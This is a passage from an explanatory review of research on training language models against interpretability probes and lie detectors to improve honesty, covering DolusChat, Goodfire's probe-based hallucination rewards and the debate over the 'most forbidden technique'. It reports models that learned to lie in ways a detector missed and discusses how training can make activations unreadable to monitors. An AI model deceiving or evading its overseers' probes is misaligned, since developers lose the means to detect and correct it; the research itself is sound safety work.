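A token with a score of 2 adds 3 to the sum, and one with a score of −1 or below adds nothing. For a linear probe, z = w · h + b, so the loss falls fastest when h moves in the direction opposite to w. The model could produce that shift by becoming more honest or by changing its activations while it keeps lying, and the loss would fall equally either way. The signal has to come from the model being trained, because a fixed copy receives only finished words, and no gradient passes through the choice of a word. Designers can hold the probe fixed or keep updating it.

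The last option uses no score. Researchers identify weights or directions that matter for factual knowledge in the original model, then keep training from changing them:

minimise task loss(W + Δ) subject to ΔX = 0

The columns of X are the inputs that a layer receives on factual questions, so the constraint leaves the layer's response to them unchanged. The model still trains on an ordinary task, but the constraint limits how it can improve. This can preserve truthfulness, but it doesn't train the model to be more truthful.

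| Entry point | What the optimiser sees | Model that provides the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Preference label | Two answers and which one won | Usually the original, before training |
| Reward | One number per answer | Either the fixed copy or the model in training |
| Loss term | The direction that lowers the probe's score | The model in training |
| Restriction | The task, with some changes ruled out | The original, before training |

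Wehner and Fritz tried two of these designs on Gemma-3-1B, a small model, with one run each. Training on preference labels from a single probe lowered the share of toxic replies from 23% to 14%, and using labels from an ordinary text classifier lowered it to 11%. The same classifier also judged the results, which gave it an advantage. Adding a probe term to the loss had a much smaller effect. Training on toxic comments raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38% without the term and to 35% with it. The two tasks differ too much to compare the designs fairly. Toxicity is also visible in the text, so a probe has less to add than it might for lying.

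### A fixed copy or the model in training

When the signal comes from a fixed copy, the copy processes the trained model's text and the probe scores the copy's activations, so training can raise the score only by changing the text. If the probe uses the trained model's own activations instead, training can also raise the score without changing the text. In the toy example with the score 2a − b, a false statement scored −2. If training added (1, −1) to all of the model's activations, that statement would score 1 and be classified as true.

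However, the fixed copy scores claims by what the original model represents, so a model that has since learned something new could lose reward for reporting it honestly. In such cases, the training rewards agreement with the earlier model rather than honesty. The trained model can also still learn wording that leads the copy to score false claims as true.

A frozen probe keeps its weights fixed while it reads the changing activations of the model in training. Such a probe can go out of date even if nobody trains the model against it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that during reinforcement learning on a coding task, a frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792.

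*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) found more stability in models that reinforcement learning had taught to bluff about whether problems were derivable. In ten runs where the models' answers had collapsed, a probe from the original model still ranked derivable problems above underivable ones, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But its average score for underivable problems had risen to between 2 and 13, and any positive score means "derivable". A training method that relied on the old threshold would therefore have mistaken underivable problems for derivable ones.

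Fixing the copy also doesn't correct a probe that learned to predict the model's output instead of the correct answer. To avoid this, *The Truth Was Never Gone* recommends fitting truth probes on both truthful and deceptive contexts when labelled examples are available.

### Rewards from an untrained Gemma

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) built the most developed fixed-copy design. They used it to try to reduce hallucinations (false or unsupported claims) in long answers by Gemma-3-12B-IT. They all work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, so they have a commercial interest in showing that activations are useful for training.

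They used about 20,000 questions on subjects such as biology, law and history, and their method has four steps:

1. Gemma answers the questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, picks out the checkable claims and grades them with the help of web search. One probe learns to locate claims in Gemma's activations, and another learns to predict whether Gemini would grade a claim as a hallucination.
2. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma gets a separate prompt asking it to maintain, retract or correct the claim and to write a suitable response.
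3. Two more probes, also trained on Gemini's verdicts, grade these responses. One predicts whether a retraction properly withdraws the false claim, and the other whether a correction replaces it with a true one. Both read the activations of the original, untrained Gemma.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the trained Gemma's weights to earn higher rewards.

The reward for a response is

reward = legibility × substance × probe score

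The original Gemma rates the first two in words, which makes it harder to earn a reward with gibberish or an off-topic reply. Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so Prasad and colleagues also adjusted the rewards to keep the ratio of corrections to retractions at about 60 to 40. Training ran for 360 steps.

The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma. This includes sampling 32 responses to each flagged claim and using the probes to choose among them. Prasad and colleagues divide the reduction into three parts:

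- 10 percentage points came from the trained model hallucinating less in the first place.
- 35 points came from placing corrections and retractions in the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.
- 13 points came from the claims that these responses resolved, after subtracting any new errors.

Reinforcement learning reduced hallucination in Gemma's unaided writing by only 10%, and the rest of the reduction requires the probes to keep running while the model is in use. The untrained Gemma also improved a lot when it had the same monitoring and its own corrections in the text. Prasad and colleagues call this improvement comparable to the 31% reduction that the trained model achieved with the corrections kept out of the text. More than half of the headline reduction was therefore possible without reinforcement learning.

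The smaller gain from training does look real. The trained model made an average of 63.4 checkable claims per answer, down from 63.6 before training, so it hadn't improved just by claiming less. With corrections in the text, the average fell to 59.1, a 7% drop, far too small to explain the 35 points. Most benchmark scores barely moved, though accuracy on MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%.

The monitor also caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, though 85% of the claims it flagged were hallucinations. Gemma corrected 22% of the hallucinations the monitor caught and retracted 36%, which together make up about a third of all its hallucinations (0.56 × 0.58 = 0.32).

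The cost savings are much more impressive. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 on computing rewards for the first 300 steps and estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, or 90 times as much. The lower figure covers only the rewards, not the Gemini verdicts needed to train the probes.

The probes predict a grader's verdict, but it is less clear whether they do this by reading Gemma's own information about a claim. Gemini, the grader, could look the claim up, while Gemma may have had no information about it. A probe could still predict the verdict from patterns such as exact dates in the lives of obscure people, which models often get wrong. This is the human simulator problem again, with Gemini in place of the human. The probes also combine activations from many tokens using a form of attention, so their success isn't evidence for a single truth direction.

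One comparison suggests that the activations contain information Gemma can't easily express in its output. Gemma rated 256 of its own responses to each hallucination on a scale of 1 to 10, and the responses it rated highest succeeded nearly 15 percentage points less often than those the probes selected. But the probes had been trained on Gemini's labels, which Gemma didn't have when rating. Gemini also judged the final results with much the same prompts that had produced those labels, so the system could have learned some of Gemini's mistakes and received credit for them. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand to limit this problem.

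Prasad and colleagues found no sign that Gemma had learned to evade the reward probes. After training, responses selected with the probes were equally successful whether the probes were applied to the original model or the trained one, although this test used a single run. They accept that longer training might change the result.

### Restoring neurons after fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning can unintentionally make a model less honest. A chat model that used to admit ignorance may start inventing answers after training on a narrow set of questions that all have answers. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, argue that such a model can still recognise what it doesn't know but has stopped saying so. They use "honesty" to mean declining questions that have no answer, such as those about invented concepts, and don't cover lying under pressure.

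Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, sharply reduced its honesty, but only 60 steps of training on examples of refusal restored much of it. Linear probes fitted to the original model still separated answerable from unanswerable questions in the fine-tuned one. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports a related pattern in some base models, which judged negated statements poorly although probes on their activations were almost perfect. Fine-tuning improved the answers without changing what the probes could detect.

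Shi and colleagues conclude that it should be enough to repair the part of the model that expresses ignorance. They first measure how much each neuron (here, a row of a weight matrix) matters for a task, using the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to its weights. They calculate this from 128 examples of honest refusal and 128 examples of the new task, and rank the neurons by

priority = s_honesty × log(s_honesty / s_task)

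A neuron with importance 0.4 for honesty and 0.1 for the task scores 0.55, while one with 0.4 for both scores 0. The top-scoring half of the neurons in each layer become candidates. Shi and colleagues select the 40% of layers where fine-tuning changed the candidates most, and reset the candidates in those layers, a fifth of the model's parameters, to their values before fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning has also changed the neurons around the restored ones, so the restored neurons no longer fit with them. A final step therefore adjusts the restored weights to move each layer's output on the honesty examples back towards the original model's. The whole process involves no further training and takes about four minutes.

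The table gives results for the HotpotQA model. F1, averaged over five test sets, combines the share of unanswerable questions the model refuses with the share of its refusals that are right. The refusal gap is the refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones.

| Version | F1 | Refusal gap | HotpotQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no repair | 52.0 | 31.1 | 30.7% |
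| Further training on refusals | 70.6 | 33.4 | 27.1% |
| Selected neurons, no adjustment | 66.0 | 33.1 | 30.4% |
| Random neurons, with adjustment | 65.4 | 36.3 | 29.6% |
| Selected neurons, with adjustment | 72.8 | 42.6 | 30.3% |

The refusal gap is a better measure than F1, because if half the questions are unanswerable, a model that refuses everything has an F1 of 67, close to several of these scores. The full method raised the average gap by 11.5 points with almost no loss on the task, although the gap shrank from 23.3 to 17.6 on FalseQA, one of the five test sets. Shi and colleagues report that their method recovers 33.25% of the lost honesty.

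The evidence that the repair works is stronger than the evidence that special honesty neurons exist. Restoring random neurons and then adjusting them produced nearly half of the repair's improvement in the refusal gap and about two-thirds of its improvement in F1. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from undoing part of the fine-tuning and fitting the result to honest examples, regardless of which neurons are changed.

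### Protecting facts during fine-tuning

It would be simpler to prevent the damage. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-Null*, restrict the directions in which fine-tuning can change a model. They start from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that leaves a weight matrix W alone and trains two much smaller matrices, A and B:

W′ = W + BA

To protect factual knowledge, they record a layer's inputs X on 256 questions from Natural Questions and find the directions in which these inputs vary least. They build A from those directions, which makes AX ≈ 0. They then train only B, so W′X ≈ WX whatever values B takes.

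The next table shows the results of training LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics. TriviaQA and Natural Questions test factual knowledge, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| Version | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.5% | 18.8% | – |
| All weights trained | 46.6% | 3.2% | 50.6% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 46.0% | 1.2% | 43.0% |
| LoRA-Null | 51.2% | 9.7% | 45.0% |

LoRA-Null kept most of the TriviaQA score but lost about half of the score on Natural Questions, the dataset that supplied its protected inputs. These tests require an exact match, and a model trained on worked solutions may phrase its answers differently, so some of the loss may not be forgetting.

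There are similar doubts about AlphaEdit, which applies this kind of projection to factual edits. *FisherEdit* (2026) found that AlphaEdit's projection matrix is almost the identity at the default settings, so it leaves most directions unprotected. *BetaEdit* (2026) found that AlphaEdit disturbs old facts more as edits accumulate, often more than MEMIT does.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, provide better evidence that training can preserve what a model already knows. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on other facts it had known before this training.

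| What training could change | New facts learned | Other known facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| MLP layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All weights, with no new facts in the data | – | 95.8% |

Training only the attention weights taught the model the question format and left its old facts nearly intact, but taught it almost no new facts. This fits the view that MLP layers are mainly responsible for storing facts. It also suggests training only the attention weights as a simple precaution when the aim is to change a model's behaviour and not its knowledge.

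For cases where the model does need new facts, Kaplan and colleagues restrict its outputs instead of its weights. They save a copy of the model after one pass through the known facts, then train with

loss = task loss + λ × KL(copy‖model)

so that the model's probabilities stay close to the copy's. Accuracy on the other known facts fell by about 2 points from its peak, compared with 15 in ordinary training, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. Penalties on changes to the weights worked much less well, leaving accuracy at 78% to 84% instead of 91%.

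They attribute this to the same overlap between keys that makes a ROME edit affect other facts. When the model learns that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, the update also pushes Milan towards Greece, in proportion to how similar the two names' internal representations are. To test this, they taught the model up to a million invented places. Accuracy on known facts fell by as much as 39 points when the names resembled real cities, but by no more than 4 when they were random codes. Even a small update can therefore do damage if its internal representations are similar to those of facts the model already stores.

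Both remedies also worked on Alpaca, an ordinary instruction-following dataset. Factual accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak with standard training, 1.7 with the output penalty, and 0.9 with attention-only training. A judge model rated instruction-following highest with the output penalty and slightly lower with attention-only training than with standard training.

Neither remedy singles out a factual subspace or circuit, and LoRA-Null, which does restrict directions, gives only partial protection. These experiments also test only whether a model still answers simple questions correctly, not whether protecting its factual knowledge would keep it from contradicting that knowledge when a user or a reward encourages it to.

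## Does training on a truth signal make models honest?

Protecting a model's factual knowledge doesn't make the model report it. Some researchers therefore want to train on the truth signal itself. Others think developers should never do this, because they would lose one of their few ways of catching a dishonest model.

### The case for a ban

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argued in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a post from March 2025, for a ban on training a model on its internal methods or on what tools such as probes reveal about them. He would train only on the model's output. Developers need those tools to detect misbehavior. If they train on the readings, he argues, the model learns to hide its thinking, and the tools stop working where developers need them most. Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) quotes his central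 argument.

The failure would also be hard to notice. A probe might still detect flattery that a model learned from training on human ratings, but if the model is trained on the probe itself and learns to satisfy it, the probe's readings will look like success.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Suppose a detector's score s is the sum of an answer's honesty, h, and an error, e. If h and e are independent and both follow a bell curve around zero, the average honesty of answers with a given score is

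average h = s × (variance of h) / (variance of h + variance of e)

If honesty (h) and error (e) have equal variances, answers that score 4 have an average honesty of 2 and an average error of 2. Picking high-scoring answers still helps, but it raises honesty by only half as much as it raises the score. Training can do worse than picking because it can produce activations and answers unlike those on which researchers measured the error. If a small change to the model raises e and only a large one raises h, most of the improvement in the score may come from e.

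Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist whom Byrnes quotes, likewise argued in 2022 that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts produces some thoughts that are more aligned and some that are just harder to detect.

*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, compares the process to natural selection. Training removes the bad behaviours that the tools detect, and further training for capability creates new ones. After many rounds, the surviving behaviours would tend to be those the tools miss. The argument also applies to developers who never train on a probe but retrain or discard a model whenever it fails an audit. The post would allow the technique if companies evaluate the version from before such training, trust the new version no more than the earlier one, and make both equally available.

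### The case for research

In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, Neel Nanda (2026) defends research on the technique, which he has worked on himself. He was responding partly to criticism of Goodfire, the company behind the feature-reward experiment. Goodfire's *Intentional Design* proposes using interpretability to predict what a model will learn from each piece of data and then changing what it learns.

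Nanda mainly argues that developers will have to train models for situations in which good behaviour is hard to specify. Some requirements may be easier to specify from the model's internals than from its output, such as that it acts for the right reasons, or that it would behave well even if it didn't know someone was watching. An honest answer and a calculated one can consist of the same words, and a reward based only on the words would then be the same for both.

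Nanda also thinks critics apply a stricter standard to internals than to anything else. All training optimises some proxy for what developers want, such as human ratings. The usual view is that developers may optimise a model's behaviour but not its written reasoning, and few people have considered the internals. Nanda sees no principled reason to draw the line there, and he thinks the answer depends on facts nobody has established yet.

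One of those facts is how easily training can break a given signal. Nanda points out that training tends to find the easiest way to lower the loss. If the model can only do well on a task by defeating the probe, the probe has to be very robust. If the model could also do well by behaving as intended, the probe only has to be harder to defeat than the good behaviour is to learn. By this reasoning, training on a truth signal should be safest when honesty barely hurts the model's performance on the rest of its training, and most dangerous when some other part of the training rewards lying.

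Nanda accepts that the strongest objection is the wish to keep interpretability as a test set. But he doubts that the test set is worth much yet, since he knows of no lie detector he trusts. He worries more about methods that keep refitting the probe during training than about those that hold it fixed. Researchers can probably fit a new probe if training defeats a fixed one, but if training defeats one refitted probe after another, the model may end up with representations that no probe can easily read. He adds that refitting would probably make the training more effective.

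The two positions overlap. Nanda argues that researchers should find out what the technique does, not that leading AI companies should use it. A commenter on his post replies that Goodfire's critics object to selling the technique to those companies, not to studying it. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether research would lead to use. Nanda thinks this is unlikely soon because changing a large company's training systems would be a lot of trouble, but another commenter estimates that the change would take at most a few days.

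Byrnes agrees with Mowshowitz about language models but argues that a brain-like design might be an exception. In his simplified account of the brain, beliefs and desires are separate systems. People feel bad when they believe a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward must be able to read beliefs. But the reward directly changes only desires, while beliefs are learned from prediction, so the reward puts no direct pressure on beliefs to become unreadable. Language models have no such separation. Byrnes later added that even the brain-like design has a weakness, because a deception the detector happens to miss would still earn a reward, and training would make it more common.

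### A lie detector that helps label answers

Cundy and Gleave tested a comparatively cautious version, in which a lie detector affects only the labels on the training data. They built DolusChat, a set of about 65,000 simulated conversations. Each gives an assistant some facts, a question, and two possible answers, one of which contradicts the facts. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it and says that usage is up.

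The experiment simulates two kinds of rater. Cheap raters prefer the deceptive answer unless someone tells them it is deceptive, and expensive raters always recognise a lie. Cundy and Gleave used 5% of the data to train a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations. Whenever the probe flags one of the remaining answers, an expensive rater checks it. They gave an undetected lie a value of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1, and converted these values into preferences:

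chance of preferring the truth = exp(value of truth) / [exp(value of truth) + exp(value of lie)]

The simulated raters therefore prefer an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time. They prefer the truth to a detected lie 88% of the time, according to both the formula and *Avoiding AI Deception*, a summary from the researchers' organisation, FAR.AI. (The paper itself gives 95%.)

An undetected lie is still the most valuable answer, so this training leaves the model an incentive to deceive. How often the labels reward lying depends on the detector's true-positive rate t, the share of lies it catches:

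share of pairs in which the lie wins = 0.12t + 0.73(1 − t)

If a detector catches 65% of lies, the lie is preferred in only about a third of the pairs. A model that can't tell which lies the detector will miss should therefore learn to be truthful.

The results were different with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's own answers to each prompt. When the detector caught 60% to 70% of lies, the models learned to produce lies that it missed, and they lied in more than 85% of their answers. When the detector caught more than 80% of lies, they lied in less than 25% of their answers.

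The table compares the original model with three trained models that Cundy and Gleave examined in detail.

| Training | Share of lies the detector caught | Share of answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of answers rather than the model's own attempts, was much less likely to produce a dishonest model. Cundy and Gleave report that DPO-trained models lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates. The original model already lied 22% of the time, partly in conversations that instructed it to lie, which makes this result less reassuring. Cundy and Gleave also suggest that DPO may be bad at learning what the detector misses. If so, its models stay fairly honest because the training is weak, and a more effective algorithm could make them less honest.

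A strong penalty for moving away from the starting model also favoured honesty. According to FAR.AI's summary, in GRPO with a detector that caught about 68% of lies, raising the penalty's coefficient from 0 to 0.5 reduced lying from a peak of 95% to as little as 25%. The penalty made much less difference when the detector caught about 90% of lies. But it works by keeping the model close to its starting version, which was already mostly honest, so it wouldn't help a developer whose starting model often lied.

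The detector in this experiment always used the original model's activations, so the evasive models got past it through their wording alone, which is broadly consistent with Byrnes's later note. The detector was still of some use against them. Most of the lies from the GRPO model in the second row scored below the threshold used in labelling, but many scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught these, but it would also have flagged more truthful answers as lies.

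Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, algorithms that don't explore, a strong penalty, and a separate monitor that isn't used for labelling. The first condition may be the hardest to meet. Their probe caught about 91% of lies with a false-positive rate of 1%, but this was on conversations like those it was trained on. They report that it also worked well on unfamiliar material in a qualitative check, although carefully chosen wording could fool it. But other probes have done far worse on lies that come from a model's training.

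It is also unclear how the results would change with larger models. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.981 on a 1-billion-parameter model to 0.995 on a 70-billion-parameter one, which should make evasion harder. But a more capable model can learn what a detector misses from fewer examples. When Cundy and Gleave used a more informative reward model (which learns to predict the raters' preferences) with GRPO, they needed a more accurate detector to keep the trained model honest. Their full training runs on models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend.

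The detector has a clear advantage over random checks only when lies are rarer than in DolusChat. Half the answers there are lies, so a detector that catches 80% of them sends about 45% of all answers to the expensive raters. Cundy and Gleave calculate that checking the same number of answers at random would also make lying reduce the model's reward on average.

### Training directly against probes

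*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, from September 2026, tests the design that should worry Mowshowitz most. The probe's score goes straight into the loss, and the model gets no other signal about how to behave. For each token, the researchers minimise

loss = sum over probes of max(0, 1 + z) + β × KL(original‖model)

The first term is the study's probe loss, summed over several probes. If three probes give a token dishonesty scores of −2, −0.5 and 0.3, they add 0, 0.5 and 1.3 to the loss. This is called a hinge loss, and it stops lowering a token's scores once they are all at or below −1. A more common loss, which never quite stops lowering them, gave very similar results in the study's harmfulness experiments.

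The second term, which the researchers call an anchor, penalises changes in the model's probabilities, but only on ordinary requests. It therefore protects the model's general abilities and, unlike the penalty in Cundy and Gleave's experiment, doesn't tie the model to its old answers on the prompts where it used to lie.

The study compares single probes with groups of probes, which it calls polytopes. A group flags a token if any of its members does. The "linear" versions read the activation directly, and the "non-linear" ones first pass it through a small extra layer. The researchers either froze the probes or updated them after every training step. To update them, they ran the same labelled replies through the changed model and continued fitting the probes to the new activations.

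They compared frozen and updated probes on harmful requests, using a Llama model after they had removed its tendency to refuse and a Mistral model that never had one. The table shows how harmful the models' replies to 40 direct requests were, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model and detector | Before training | Frozen | Updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, linear probe | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| Mistral 7B, non-linear polytope | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
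| Llama 3 8B, linear probe | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3 8B, non-linear polytope | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.05 |

With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but the models kept giving harmful replies. Updating the probes made the training work, as Nanda had expected.

But the models didn't learn to refuse. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of replies in the versions trained with updated probes. The Llama model often reinterpreted a request, for example by answering a question about making a bomb with a recipe for fajitas. Many other replies, especially from Mistral, were broken text. Training with a probe can steer a model away from certain replies without specifying what a good reply would be.

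The change was also fragile. After the researchers trained the Llama models further on 400 harmless conversations, the harmfulness score of the version trained with the updated polytope rose from 0.09 to 0.83. The score of the standard Llama model, which had ordinary safety training, barely changed. The researchers didn't run this test for honesty.

### Honesty under pressure

To train for honesty, the researchers used Qwen3-14B, which writes out its reasoning. They trained the probes on replies in Liars' Bench that other models had written after being told to lie or be honest. They then tested Qwen on 100 questions from MASK, the benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked plainly.

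| Detector, updated during training | Honesty on MASK |
|---|---|
| None | 0.47 |
| Linear probe | 0.63 |
| Non-linear polytope | 0.70 |
| Linear polytope | 0.75 |

General abilities changed little, and the replies remained coherent. When asked to write an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original Qwen invented whistleblowers and a secret congressional hearing. The version trained with the non-linear polytope replied that the animal was real and described the fossil evidence. It also claimed that museum staff had first labelled a *T. rex* skeleton as a *Diplodocus*, which appears to be false. MASK counts the reply as honest because it checks only whether the reply says the animal existed.

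The gain from 0.47 to 0.75 is too large to attribute to chance, but the exact figures are uncertain. With 100 questions, each score has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, so the ranking of the three detectors could easily change in a larger test. The researchers also used the same 100 questions to choose the best of up to 30 saved versions of each model, which inflates the scores. A language model judged the answers. The researchers trained only one model, Qwen3-14B, for honesty.

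They report no honesty results for frozen probes either, so their evidence that the probes need updating comes from the harmfulness experiments. They also don't compare their method with training Qwen directly on honest answers. In the harmfulness experiments, DPO with 5,000 pairs of replies gave a similar trade-off between safety and general ability, and the probes had an advantage only on smaller datasets. If the same holds for honesty, a developer with enough examples could get the benefit without putting the probes at risk.

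Probes trained on instructed deception may partly detect whether a model is following an instruction to deceive. Many MASK questions pressure the model with such an instruction, like the request for the article about *T. rex*. The training may therefore have taught Qwen to resist requests to lie. That would be useful, but it is different from stopping a model that lies without being asked to.

### Can researchers still read the model afterwards?

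By Mowshowitz's argument, this training should make dishonesty harder to detect. To check, the researchers fitted new linear probes to the trained models. The new probes had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 on instructed lies of the kind used in training, compared with 0.99 for the original Qwen. The researchers then tested other replies, with 100 lies and 100 honest answers in each set.

| Replies the new probes had to classify | Original model | Trained with linear probe | Trained with non-linear polytope |
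|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Lies in a persuasion game | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| MASK | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

These results count against the strongest form of the objection, that any training on a probe quickly destroys the ability to probe. They also count against Nanda's worry about updated probes, at least at this scale. Harmfulness stayed readable as well, even in the models that had defeated a frozen probe. Reading became harder only in some later layers of models from the harmfulness runs in which the researchers discarded the probe and fitted a new one after every step.

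The main test is easy, however. It measures whether the trained Qwen's activations still distinguish honest replies from lies that other models wrote, but a monitor has to catch the lies that the trained model itself still tells. MASK comes closer to that situation, but a probe fitted to instructed lies already performed poorly there before training, so it had little room to get worse. The reported readings also leave out the linear polytope, which produced the largest gain in honesty.

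Fitting a new probe also requires labelled examples of the behaviour. Researchers had plenty of these for instructed lies, but they wouldn't have them for a kind of deception they didn't know the model had learned, which is the case that concerns Mowshowitz most.

### Harder tests

The honesty experiment ran for only 30 steps of 16 prompts each, or 480 prompts in all, while Cundy and Gleave's GRPO runs generated 150,000 answers. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because each answer provides more information when the training can calculate how to lower the probe's score, but developers would probably train for much longer than 30 steps. Researchers should extend the training, weaken the anchor, and add a second reward that favours lying, since real training sometimes does. They could then plot honesty against the probe's score to see whether honesty stalls or falls while the score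 keeps improving. Testing several sizes of model would show whether this happens sooner in more capable ones.

To test whether training on a model's internals makes developers' monitors less reliable, researchers need detectors that had no influence on the training, including on the choice of which saved version to keep. These detectors should differ from the training probe in data, layer and method, and researchers should test them on lies that the trained model writes itself. A second model, trained to the same level of honesty using only its answers, would serve as a control. If the detectors got worse on the first model but not on the second, training on internals would be the cause. If they got equally worse on both, the cause would be something else, such as the remaining lies being harder to detect.

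MASK treats the answer a model gives without pressure as its belief, but training could change that answer along with the ones it gives under pressure. A stricter test would use beliefs that researchers have confirmed in other ways. They could train a model on synthetic documents until it used a false claim about baking temperatures across many unrelated tasks, then train it for honesty with a probe fitted to true and false statements on other subjects. If a user pressed it for the real temperature, an honest model would still give the false one because it believes it. A model that had learned to say what data labelers would approve of would give the correct temperature, and any ordinary benchmark would rate it as more honest.
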